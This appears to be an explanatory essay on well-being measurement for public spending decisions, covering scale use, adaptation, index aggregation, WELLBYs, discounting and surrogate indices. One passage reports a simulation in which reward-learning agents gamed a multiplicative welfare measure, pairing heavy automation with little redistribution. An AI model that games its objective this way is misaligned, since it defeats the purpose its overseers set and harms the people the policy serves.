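Two residents who feel equally well may give different numbers when asked to rate their well-being. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences in scale use with calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing. One asks how dark a grey circle is, from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so differences in the ratings mostly reflect how people use the scale.

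Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habit with two figures, a shift and a stretch, relative to a reference person:

answer = shift + stretch × reference person's answer

Suppose the reference person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70. Anna rates them at 40, 60 and 80, so she has a shift of 10 and a stretch of 1. Ben likes extremes and rates them at 10, 50 and 90, so he has a shift of −50 and a stretch of 2. If both then rate their life satisfaction at 80, the formula can convert their answers to the reference person's scale. Anna's becomes 80 − 10 = 70 and Ben's becomes (80 + 50) / 2 = 65, so Anna is more satisfied even though they gave the same answer.

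The main sample was 3,358 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They answered nine visual questions and nine about short descriptions of a life. About three fifths of the variation in how they used the scale carried over from one topic to another. The rest was specific to the topic, so questions about grey circles cannot correct for all the variation.

Correcting for differences in how people used the scale barely changed which groups had higher life satisfaction, but it changed several results for anxiety. People used the scale more similarly near 70, the average satisfaction answer, than at lower values. When Benjamin and colleagues also allowed for random error, the apparent inequality in well-being fell by more than half. Officials who wanted to know whether the gap between villages and towns was growing could therefore mistake a difference in how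 people use the scale for a difference in well-being.

The method works better for groups than for individuals, because a handful of calibration questions gives a noisy estimate for any one person. Following the same person over time removes only part of the problem, because people's answering habits change. When the team retested people, typically after seven weeks, about half of the variation in shifts and nearly 90 percent of the variation in stretches had persisted.

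### Whether the steps are equal

Averaging people's answers means treating every step on the scale as the same size, so that moving from 3 to 4 counts as much as moving from 7 to 8. Governments that count WELLBYs, each worth one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, make the same assumption.

There is some evidence that people treat the steps on a life satisfaction scale as roughly equal. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) draw this conclusion from a review of experiments in which people divided a range into equal parts without being told to. In one, people matched ages to five labels from young to old, and each label covered about fifteen years.

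Steps on the answer scale that are only roughly equal may not be good enough for comparing the sizes of gains. Suppose true well-being rises with the square of the answer. Moving from 3 to 4 is then worth 7 units (16 − 9), and moving from 7 to 8 is worth 15 (64 − 49). Both are still gains, but the second is about twice the first. A replication of more than 40,000 published estimates found a similar pattern, in which the signs held up but the relative sizes did not.

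The sign of a change in the average is most reliable when everyone moves in the same direction. The clinic closures are harder to judge because some people lose and others gain. If a villager falls from 4 to 3 and a parent in town rises from 7 to 8, the average doesn't change. If well-being is the square of the reported score, the pair gains 8 units overall, but it loses if the steps lower on the scale are larger. The survey would show who gained and who lost, but officials could not tell from the average whether the exchange was worth making.

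### One question or seventy

Blanchflower, an economist at Dartmouth College, complains more broadly that the Global Flourishing Study papers he criticises report 68 variables and never explain which to rely on when they conflict. He thinks most of them measure the same thing and that two might be enough, for example one for belonging and one for anxiety.

In their August 2026 reply, *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues agree that the survey method probably affects results and that this deserves more attention. They point out that each person answers by the same method in every wave, which should make changes within a country more trustworthy than differences between countries. They also concede that most traits are measured with a single question and that the questions still reflect Western ideas.

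They still defend using many variables, and on this point they have the stronger case. Across countries, life evaluation rises with GDP per person while meaning falls. People who suffered abuse as children report lower well-being on most measures as adults, but they also volunteer and give to charity more. A single variable would hide both facts. But Blanchflower's question about which measure to believe still needs an answer, because the officials have one budget and cannot follow 68 measures at once.

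### Why answers stay flat while countries grow rich

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people and richer countries report higher satisfaction than poorer ones, but when a country grows richer over decades, its average reported satisfaction often barely changes. Some economists dispute this, and average reported satisfaction has risen in China and in Central and Eastern Europe. It has stayed roughly flat in most of Western Europe and in the United States.

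Easterlin also noticed that people usually rate their past lower than their present, as if life had improved. If it had, the average rating of the present should have risen over the years, but it did not.

One explanation is adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill, in which people come to expect what they have. A mother who grew up without an indoor bathroom rates her life a 6, and so does her daughter thirty years later with a bathroom, a car and antibiotics. On this account, the daughter feels no better than her mother did because her expectations rose along with her comforts. She rates the past low because she imagines living in it with today's expectations.

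The other explanation is rescaling, a change over time in what people mean by the same number. The daughter does feel better, but her idea of the best possible life has also improved, so a 6 now stands for a better life than it used to. Prati and Senik write the difference like this, where *c* is a person's circumstances, *a* their aspirations, *h* the feeling and *f* the way they turn a feeling into a number:

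- Adaptation: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))
- Rescaling: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

Adaptation means that higher aspirations change how the daughter feels, while rescaling means that they change only how she reports it. Both produce the same flat line. Prati and Senik ask what the record would look like if rescaling were the explanation. They acknowledge that no study has definitively separated the two, and they don't claim to have done so themselves.

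### Rebuilding the American record

Prati and Senik apply the same two ideas as Benjamin and colleagues to changes over time. If the worst possible life moves up by *k* points and each step becomes *d* times as large, a feeling *h* on the original scale produces the answer (*h* − *k*) / *d*. A feeling of 8 produces an answer of 7.3 if each step grows by a tenth, or 6 if the whole scale moves up by two points.

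They estimate the change from people's ratings of their own past. In 1959 Americans rated themselves 6.58 on the ladder on average. In 1964 a new sample averaged 6.81 for the present and 5.92 for five years earlier. The 1964 sample thus rated life in 1959 lower than the 1959 sample had.

Poor memory could explain some of that. Prati and Senik therefore interviewed 1,647 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart, on the assumption that nobody's scale changes much in a fortnight. People recalled their earlier answer as 0.12 points too low. Adding this back turns 5.92 into 6.04, so a life that Americans rated at 6.58 on the scale of 1959 was worth 6.04 on the scale of 1964. There are two simple ways to read the difference:

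1. If the whole scale shifted, it moved up by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54 points. The average of 6.81 in 1964 then equals 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35 on the 1959 scale.
2. If the scale stretched from a fixed zero, each step grew by a factor of 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.09. The average then equals 6.81 × 1.09, or about 7.42.

The reported gain of 0.23 points becomes a gain of about 0.8 either way. (The paper's printed formula for the shift adds the memory correction where its formula for the stretch implies subtracting it. The calculation here subtracts it.)

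Prati and Senik repeat this step for each five-year period up to 2004–2008. Reported satisfaction shows no clear trend once they allow for changes in the source of the data. The corrected index roughly doubles if the scale shifted and reaches 17.2, about two and a half times its starting value, if the scale stretched. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period, so on these assumptions well-being rose along with income and the paradox disappears.

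The results are hard to take literally. On the stretched scale, an American who answered 3 in 2008 had a better life than the average American of 1959, and the average life in 2008 was far above anything that people in 1959 had thought possible. On the shifted scale, the worst life in 2008 would have been rated 5.57 in 1959. Prati and Senik doubt that the scale only shifted. Any error repeated across the nine steps of the chain also accumulates. If the true memory error were 0.22 instead of 0.12, the shifted index would end almost a point lower. Prati and Senik still found an increase when they tried errors of up to 0.6, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

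### Testing the corrected index

The correction sometimes makes the present look worse. Ukrainians gave the same average answer in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, while the corrected index fell by about two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by the raw answers but a bad year by the corrected index. The corrected results are easier to believe, because war and lockdown probably made people's lives worse.

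Prati and Senik also checked whether the index responds to events in people's lives, using 27,485 observations from a German panel in the 1980s and a British online panel of 990 people in 2023 and 2024. In the German data, events including marriage, childbirth and unemployment explained 1.1 percent of the changes in ordinary satisfaction and 1.5 or 2.2 percent of the changes in the corrected index. In the British data, the correction raised the figure from 2.8 percent to at least 10 percent. Before the correction, the birth of a child was associated with lower satisfaction in Germany. After it, the effect was positive, but under the shift version it was too small to distinguish from chance.

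Some results did not improve. In the stretch version, the German estimate of the loss for a new widow or widower fell from 0.60 points to almost nothing. That is hard to believe, although there were only 70 cases. In the shift version, the loss grew to 0.80 points instead.

A deeper problem with this test is that the index could follow life events closely even if people had no memory of how they used to feel. In the shift version, a person's corrected change is today's answer minus their rating of the past in the same interview, apart from the small memory adjustment. Someone who has just married may reason that last year must have been worse and rate it lower. Easterlin thought that people reconstruct the past in just this way. The same problem weakens another check. The corrected change correlated at up to 0.60 with people's answers on whether they were more or less satisfied than a year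 before, but the two are based on nearly the same question.

Other evidence is mixed. Prati and Senik cite a lottery for permission to move to New Zealand. Winners earned much more afterwards and said that their position had improved, but their well-being scores did not rise, which is consistent with rescaling. Most respondents in Prati and Senik's own survey also felt that their idea of a 0 or a 10 had changed. However, Odermatt and Stutzer used recalled answers in the German panel to study people after major life events, and concluded that rescaling could not fully explain why satisfaction returned towards its old level, so some of the return seems to be real adaptation.

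Comparing the effect of the same event in different decades would test for stretching without relying on people's memories. If each step on the scale had become 2.42 times as large, as Prati and Senik estimate for the stretch version, a job loss that once lowered people's answers by 1 point would now lower them by only about 0.4. A steady shrinkage would favour stretching, provided that losing a job had not become easier to bear. If the effects stayed the same, that would cast doubt on the stretch but not on the shift, because moving the whole scale leaves the gaps between people unchanged.

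### Thirty years of answers

For the region, the verdict on the AI system could depend more on the choice between these explanations than on anything the system did. Prati and Senik estimate that the French scale either stretched by 1.9 percent a year between 2016 and 2023 or moved up by 0.12 points a year. Suppose the region's scale changed at the same rate for thirty years, and residents answered 7 on average at the beginning and at the end. Taken at face value, their answers show no improvement. But the final 7 is worth 12.3 on the original scale if the scale stretched, and 10.6 if it shifted. By comparison, becoming unemployed lowered satisfaction in the German panel by 0.84 points.

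Calibration questions would help only a little. Having residents rate the same grey circle in the first year and the thirtieth would reveal a general change in how they use numbers, but not a change in their idea of the best possible life, which doesn't affect how they rate a circle.

The officials could collect recalled answers from the first survey onwards and repeat some interviews two weeks later to measure local memory errors. This is worth the expense because a similar exercise found an error of about 0.45 points in South Africa, more than three times the American figure. They could also ask residents how long they waited for a doctor and how many friends they saw last week. A week or a friend means the same in both surveys, so the officials could tell whether the villagers had more company than before, though not how much better it made them feel.

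## Combining many dimensions and many people into one verdict

Even with flawless survey answers, the officials would have many numbers to weigh when deciding how to spend one budget. If residents' health improves while their friendships decline, the officials still have to decide whether the region is better off. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, points out that a dashboard, which displays each indicator separately, cannot settle this. Officials who don't write down a rule for combining the numbers still apply one when they choose between plans, but nobody has examined it.

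### Two plans and three rules

Suppose the AI system offers two plans and forecasts how residents would score, from 0 to 10, on VanderWeele's six domains. Plan A moves clinics, libraries and post offices out of the villages and spends the savings on a hospital, schools and jobs in the main town. Residents score 8 in five domains but only 2 in relationships. Plan B keeps services local, and residents score 6.5 in every domain.

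| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Geometric mean | 6.35 | 6.5 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 6.5 | B |

For the arithmetic mean, the officials add the six scores and divide by six. Every point counts the same, so Plan A's lead of 1.5 points in each of five domains outweighs its deficit of 4.5 in relationships. But if relationships get more than a quarter of the total weight, Plan B wins on the arithmetic mean too.

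The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six scores, which makes low scores matter more. Under Plan A, raising relationships from 2 to 3 would add 0.44 to the result, while raising health from 8 to 9 would add only 0.13. This is still weak protection against very low scores, because Plan A would tie if relationships rose to just over 2.3. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the survey ran from 2 to 12 and every answer moved up by two points, Plan A would win by 8.58 to 8.5, though nobody's life had changed. A gradual change in how people use the scale could therefore change which plan wins.

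The minimum counts only the worst domain. Officials who used it would reject Plan A, but they would also reject a plan that scored 10 in five domains and 6.4 in the sixth, which few residents would want.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues add the scores and then put limits on what the sum may justify. Their six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Spiritual well-being covers meaning, hope and moral orientation, with or without religion, and planetary well-being covers the health of ecosystems. Flourishing, *F*, is the weighted sum of the six, with weights *ω* that add up to 1:

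*F* = *ω*₁ physical + *ω*₂ emotional + *ω*₃ financial + *ω*₄ relational + *ω*₅ spiritual + *ω*₆ planetary

A similar sum combines different people's flourishing and can give more weight to those who are worse off. Ruan and colleagues do not require the weights to add up to 1, so *F* could be a total or an average across the population. The choice matters when a policy changes the population's size.

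Return on Flourishing is the change in *F* divided by the resources spent:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

A £30 million scheme that raises *F* from 6.0 to 6.3 returns 0.01 points per million pounds. A £1 million scheme that raises *F* by 0.02 returns twice as much per pound, but improves life in the region only a fifteenth as much. This ratio helps officials compare rival ways to spend the same sum, but it is a poor guide to how much they should do.

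British officials have had this problem with benefit-cost ratios, which divide a project's benefits by its costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), which examined the government's manual for judging spending proposals, found that decision makers still gave the ratios too much emphasis. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the ministry had revised the manual so that officials would no longer base investment decisions solely on single figures of this kind.

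Ruan and colleagues would not rely on their ratio alone either. They would ordinarily approve or expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a level agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about cause.
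5. The project does at least as well as other feasible designs.

Any scheme that raises *F* meets the requirement of a positive return, because costs are positive. The scheme that raises *F* by 0.3 would meet it even at a cost of £30 billion. Cost affects approval only when officials compare designs.

The limits on losses affect the verdict more. A floor is a minimum level, in one dimension or for one group, that must be met regardless of gains elsewhere. If every domain in the region starts at 6 and the officials have set a floor of 4, Plan A fails even though it raises the average to 7.

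Limits on the losses of particular groups matter because an average can hide those losses. Suppose 5,000 villagers each lose 4 points on the relationships score. The average falls by 0.02 across a million residents and by 0.1 across 200,000 rural residents. Officials will see the full 4-point loss only if they treat the villagers as a separate group. The protection therefore depends largely on how officials define the groups before the results come in.

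Ruan and colleagues apply the rule to their imaginary service firm with 2,000 changed jobs. The firm introduces AI in stages over twelve months, so that units still waiting for the system can serve as a provisional comparison. It redesigns the system because of the workers' losses, then tests it again against the same starting figures. But Ruan and colleagues don't say how large those losses are or set a floor to compare them with. Their example shows that the rule can stop a profitable project, but it gives a real firm little help in deciding how large a loss is too large.

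### Putting the sum inside the machine

Ruan and colleagues also propose an objective for AI systems to maximise:

*R* = *α*Π + *β**F*

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and *α* and *β* are weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, *β* should approach 1, so that flourishing comes to dominate. The formula does not guarantee this, because if developers measure Π in pounds while *F* runs from 0 to 10, profit will outweigh flourishing even when *β* is 1, unless they make *α* very small.

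If *α* is zero, the system maximises flourishing alone, and with equal weights it chooses Plan A, which the approval conditions forbid. The deeper problem is that the conditions limit trade-offs between dimensions, while the weighted sum allows any loss in one dimension if the gains in others are large enough.

The proposal is in tension with Ruan and colleagues' own warning that their framework is not a ready-made reward function. They describe Return on Flourishing as a decision aid with guardrails, and they say that estimating effects on flourishing fast enough for an AI objective is an unsolved problem. The proposal and the warning are compatible if people apply the five conditions before approving a system and review it often. Between reviews, though, a system that adjusts thousands of budget lines would follow the formula, which contains none of the conditions.

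Developers could write the floors into the objective, so that the system maximises *R* only among plans that keep every dimension and every group above its minimum. This would exclude Plan A, but not a version of it that scored 4.1 for relationships, because the usual trade-offs still apply above the floors.

An AI objective also needs scores that arrive quickly. Ruan and colleagues consider surveys too slow and expensive for firms that are adopting AI rapidly, and want to pair them with records that update in real time, such as healthcare use, workforce data and environmental monitoring. This would help the officials notice trouble sooner. But before they can add a record to *F*, they have to decide whether a higher number is better or worse. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce and birth rates among the indicators of relational well-being. Fewer divorces may mean that marriages are happier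 or that unhappy spouses can no longer afford to separate, whereas a survey question about satisfaction with one's relationships makes clear which answers are better.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the dimensions' scores might seem to make separate floors unnecessary, since a zero in any dimension makes the whole product zero. Ruan and colleagues cite an AI benchmark that uses a geometric mean for this reason, although their own *F* is a plain sum.

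Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability to judge how far an economy should automate. The scores depend on the depth of automation, the amount of redistribution and the share of people in work, all of which governments can influence. No amount of automation counts as beneficial if redistribution is below a certain level.

Kandasamy tested the measure in a simulation with three sets of policies, modelled on the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. Simulated agents that followed rules derived from the formula came close to the level of automation that Kandasamy had calculated as best. Agents that learned only from the reward satisfied the measure in a way that defeated its purpose. They found a different solution, with a lot of automation and little redistribution, in which the well-being score dominated.

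Multiplication allows this because the product stays the same if one score halves while another doubles. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs its own separately enforced floor. The simulation cannot predict what a real government would do, but it is good evidence that multiplying scores does not remove the need for floors.

The best-known index of this type is the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. It has combined them using a geometric mean since 2010. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula hid troubling trade-offs, especially the low value it gave to longer lives in poor countries.

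The index's scales show the problem. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, and income runs from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the income score. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an average income of $1,000, a rise of about $60 in average income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy and restore the country's score. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an average income of $50,000, it would take a rise of about $5,550.

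The gap is smaller as a share of income, at 6 percent against 11 percent, and $60 does more for a poor family than for a rich one. Even so, a few years of ordinary growth could move a poor country up the index while its clinics were failing and its people were dying younger, and readers could not tell this from its ranking alone.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP faced the same difficulty for every country at once. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, and a year later it recommended a dashboard of 31 indicators. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. The list includes life satisfaction, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent.

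The group also wanted a few headline figures to publish alongside GDP, because a complicated dashboard cannot compete with a single number for attention. But its members could not agree on any. They describe two possibilities:

- Take household income per person and adjust it for inequality. Countries more equal than a fixed reference level move up, and less equal ones move down.
- Make the same adjustment, then reduce the figure further where health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark.

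For the broader figure, statisticians would need to know how much income people would give up for an improvement in each dimension. Researchers have estimates for life expectancy but not yet for some other dimensions. The group considers the equal weights in the Human Development Index easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". It also thinks that deriving the weights from statistical patterns in the data still involves value judgements and only makes them harder to see.

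The group says that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings cannot meaningfully be turned into metrics, and wants legal commitments and strong institutions to guard against them. For the region, this would mean treating certain rights as fixed limits, so that no gain in *F* could justify violating them.

Governments have not yet settled the matter. According to the United Nations (2026), member states met in June 2026 to discuss the scope of a negotiating process.

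### Letting each resident do the combining

The WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It needs no separate weights for each dimension because people weigh up their own lives when they rate their satisfaction. A resident who cares most about her friends can give them more weight than a neighbour who cares most about his health would.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* explains that the low figure comes from the value the British government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the high figure from research on how income affects life satisfaction. If a policy raises a participant's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year.

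Officials can also compare programmes by their cost per WELLBY, without putting a monetary value on a WELLBY. In one of HM Treasury's examples, an eight-week support programme costs £2,000 per patient and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. A group programme costs £550 per patient and raises satisfaction by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY. It helps each patient slightly less, but the same budget reaches more than three times as many patients.

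Suppose better schools raise satisfaction by 0.1 points for 50,000 people, a gain of 5,000 WELLBYs a year, while closing the village clinics lowers it by 0.5 points for 5,000 villagers, a loss of 2,500. The plan passes, with a net gain of 2,500 WELLBYs a year, worth £32.5 million.

The WELLBY price is uncertain, because other methods give different values for the same harm. In a 2018 study for the water company Anglian Water, Fujiwara and colleagues estimated how much floods lowered customers' life satisfaction. HM Treasury applied its WELLBY price to those estimates and put the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000. Customers' answers to a survey about reducing the risk of such a flood implied a value of about £101,500. HM Treasury suggests the difference may be partly because the WELLBY estimate used floods people had lived through, while the survey described a hypothetical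 one.

Ruan and colleagues object that a single summary answer can hide decline in one part of life, but officials can address this by publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

A more basic uncertainty is what the answers describe. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) show in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that researchers make conflicting assumptions about this, sometimes when using the same data. Economists often put a price on unemployment by comparing its effect on life ratings with the effect of income. The resulting figure is a one-time cost if a rating describes how life is going at present, but a cost for every year if it describes a whole lifetime, which makes the total many times higher.

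Anyone who counts WELLBYs assumes that each answer covers one year. If a mother answers 8 today partly because she expects her daughter to do well, and answers 8 again next year for the same reason, the sum counts some of the daughter's future twice. Benjamin and colleagues favour creative research with these answers but think policymakers will probably need more evidence about what the answers mean.

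### Whose gains count for more

A WELLBY has the same value whoever receives it. HM Treasury considers inequality in a separate step, in which officials can use welfare weights to value a pound more when it goes to someone poorer.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that HM Treasury commissioned, recommend this formula, in effect:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^1.25

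Someone with half the reference income gets a weight of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Suppose town families with the reference income would pay £50 million a year for the better schools, and villagers with half that income would pay £25 million to keep the clinics. The schools have the higher unweighted value, but weighting raises the villagers' loss to about £60 million, so the clinics stay open. Freeman and Groom found that British departments use such weights inconsistently, and they want them used in every appraisal.

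The same weights do not transfer easily to WELLBYs. One reason to give a poor person's pound more weight is that an extra pound improves their life more. If so, their life satisfaction should already rise by more, and weighting the WELLBYs by income would count that difference twice.

Officials who want to give priority to people with worse lives could weight by well-being instead. In the clinic example, a weight above 2 on the villagers' losses would reverse the decision. Weighting by well-being would also suit the retired man better than weighting by income, which would not reflect his loneliness if he had a good pension.

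### A gain that arrives in thirty years

Governments usually count a benefit for less the later it arrives, a practice called discounting. HM Treasury, in *Discounting* (2026), builds its standard rate of 3.5 percent a year from three parts:

- 0.5 percent for impatience, meaning society's preference for having benefits sooner.
- 1 percent for the risk of disasters and other large shocks that nobody can predict.
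- 2 percent because people will probably be richer, so that an extra pound will matter less to them.

To find today's value of a benefit, officials divide it by (1 + rate) once for each year they have to wait. Imagine a plan that costs villagers 500 WELLBYs this year and gives today's six-year-olds 1,000 WELLBYs in thirty years, when they are thirty-six:

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Today's value of 1,000 WELLBYs in year 30 | Verdict |
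|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | standard British rate in February 2026 | 356 | reject |
| 3% | rate that Freeman and Groom recommend | 412 | reject |
| 1.5% | British rate for health | 640 | accept |
| 0.5% | impatience alone | 861 | accept |
| 0% | no discounting | 1,000 | accept |

The verdict changes at a rate of about 2.3 percent. The Treasury has said it will cut the standard rate to 3 percent, as the radio station WDEZ reported before the October 2026 budget, but on these figures the officials would still reject the plan at 3 percent.

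There is a good argument against using either of the two highest rates here. More than half of the 3.5 percent reflects the expectation that future people will be richer. Extra money is worth less to richer people, but an extra year of healthy life is worth just as much. HM Treasury therefore leaves this part out when discounting health effects, which gives the rate of 1.5 percent. The same reasoning seems to apply to a point of life satisfaction.

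Freeman and Groom would reach a similar result with a different method. They want departments to discount health at 3 percent, like everything else, but to let its monetary value rise over time, perhaps by 2 percent a year. If the officials treated WELLBYs this way, the later gain would be worth about 746 today and the plan would pass.

Impatience is harder to justify when one group makes the sacrifice and another, perhaps not yet born, receives the benefit. At 0.5 percent a year, a person's well-being in thirty years counts for about 14 percent less only because it comes later. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, concluded that such discounting was ethically indefensible for projects that irreversibly transfer significant wealth from the future to the present. HM Treasury asks for a second calculation without impatience, but only when a project's effects last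 more than fifty years.

Freeman and Groom would keep the 0.5 percent, relying on expert opinion and on evidence they admit is scarce. They would drop the second calculation and have departments publish the undiscounted, year-by-year benefits of projects that span generations, so that people can debate fairness separately. Residents of the region would then see 500 WELLBYs lost now and 1,000 gained later, before anyone discounted the gain.

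Return on Flourishing has no discount rate, but the choice of end date has much the same effect, because Ruan and colleagues subtract *F* at one date from *F* at a later one. If the officials calculate it after five years, the six-year-old will be eleven, and nothing that happens to her after that will count.

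## Predicting long-run outcomes from early indicators

The officials must decide whether to keep following the AI system's advice on schools long before the six-year-old at the village school turns thirty-six. They can use only early results, such as exam marks, attendance and perhaps a survey of eleven-year-olds. Researchers call an early outcome a surrogate when they use it to predict a later one they have not yet observed. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as tumour size, to predict how long a patient will live.

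The real-time records that Ruan and colleagues recommend would give the officials more surrogates sooner. But the officials can use a surrogate only if they know how it relates to the later outcome, and they would have to learn that from people who are already thirty-six.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of a late outcome. The method requires data on two groups. For the first, researchers know who received the treatment (the programme or policy they want to judge) and what happened soon afterwards. For the second, they know both the early outcomes and the late one, but not who was treated.

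In the region, the first group might be today's eleven-year-olds, some of whom attend schools that the AI system redesigned. The second might be thirty-six-year-olds whose old school records survive. The calculation then has three stages, which Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, set out in much this way:

1. Among the thirty-six-year-olds, the officials fit an equation that predicts life satisfaction now from school records then. Suppose each extra point on a test marked out of 100 goes with 0.01 points more life satisfaction, and each extra close friend at age eleven goes with 0.1 points more.
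2. They put each of today's pupils through the same equation. The result, a predicted life satisfaction at thirty-six, is the pupil's surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index in the redesigned schools with the average in the others.

If the redesign raised test scores by 10 points but reduced the number of close friends pupils had by 0.5 on average, the predicted effect on the late outcome is 10 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points. The officials don't have to argue about whether test scores matter more than friends, because the weights come from data on the older residents' lives. They still have to choose the late outcome, and if they had chosen income at thirty-six, the weight on friends might have been close to zero.

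In symbols, *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early outcomes and *X* whatever the officials knew about each person beforehand. The index is the expected value of *Y* for someone with a given *S* and *X*:

index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

The difference in the average index between treated and untreated people equals the true long-run effect if three assumptions hold. First, the two groups of pupils must have been alike before the redesign, apart from differences the officials can adjust for. A lottery for school places would satisfy this assumption.

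The second assumption, known as surrogacy, is that the redesign affects adult life only through the early outcomes on record. Among pupils with the same marks, friends and background, knowing who went to a redesigned school must not help predict adult life satisfaction. This is a strong assumption. Athey and colleagues note, for example, that smaller classes may raise later earnings through social skills that exams don't capture. Recording more early outcomes makes the assumption more plausible. It also helps when teachers drill pupils for one exam, since the drilling is unlikely to improve every other measure as well.

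The third is comparability. A pupil with a given record at eleven must have the same prospects as the older residents who had that record at the same age.

Nobody can test these assumptions with the two groups alone, because neither contains anyone whose treatment and late outcome are both known. The officials would have to trust the forecast for decades before they could check it, unless somebody had already tried the same index on a similar programme.

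### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the long-run outcome was already known. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Californian welfare recipients either to a job programme, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), or to a comparison group that could not use it, and followed them for nine years. Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

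The team set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to estimate them from the first few quarters. They used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later work, ignoring who had been in the programme. They also calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

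| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect on employment, while the naive estimate was almost double the true effect. The programme had moved people into work quickly, but their advantage then shrank. The index discounted the early gain because records from the other counties showed that having a job early on was only loosely tied to having one years later. The true effect on earnings was $249 a quarter, and with the same six quarters of data the index gave $239 and the naive method $327.

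This is an impressive result, but the region's problem is harder. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, and about 30 percent of the programme's total effect on employment had already happened by then, whereas an eleven-year-old pupil's adult life has not yet begun. The second group also came from the same state, California, and the same years as the first.

Because the team actually had all the data, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable from about the fifth quarter, when knowing who had been in the programme added little to the prediction. Comparability failed because, with six quarters of data, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early records, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still close to the true value.

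Athey and colleagues also used the six quarters of data to calculate the range of possible effects when they dropped one assumption at a time. The true effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability. Both ranges include the possibility that the programme reduced employment, so most of the precision in the figure of 6.1 comes from the assumptions. The researchers accept that any single application is open to doubt, and they propose a public library of indices that have matched the long-run results of several experiments.

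### Other tests

Bernard and colleagues ran the same kind of check on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, which had followed people for 5 to 20 years after treatments such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever version of the method they used. If residents' life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, that error is 0.1 points, which is larger than the predicted effect of the redesigned schools.

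The most likely reasons are an imperfect prediction equation and missing surrogates, since a treatment can help people in ways that nobody recorded early on. Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That works for a cash grant, where the unrecorded effects are probably good. It would be dangerous for the officials, because closing clinics or lengthening the school day could easily have bad unrecorded effects, which would make the index too high. The trials also did not establish whether the error grows with the length of the forecast, which the officials most need to know.

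Companies that run websites and apps have tested surrogates far more often than governments have, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares the index with results after two months at Netflix. The two matched about 95 percent of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect, but a high match rate was easy to reach because most changes had no such effect. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 percent also looked good after two months. The index identified only 65 percent of all the changes that looked good after two months.

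*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another commercial test, in which the index matched the effect on 18-month revenue once the first month had passed. A policy chosen to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. As in California, the index predicted the long-run result fairly well, while the raw early result was a poor predictor.

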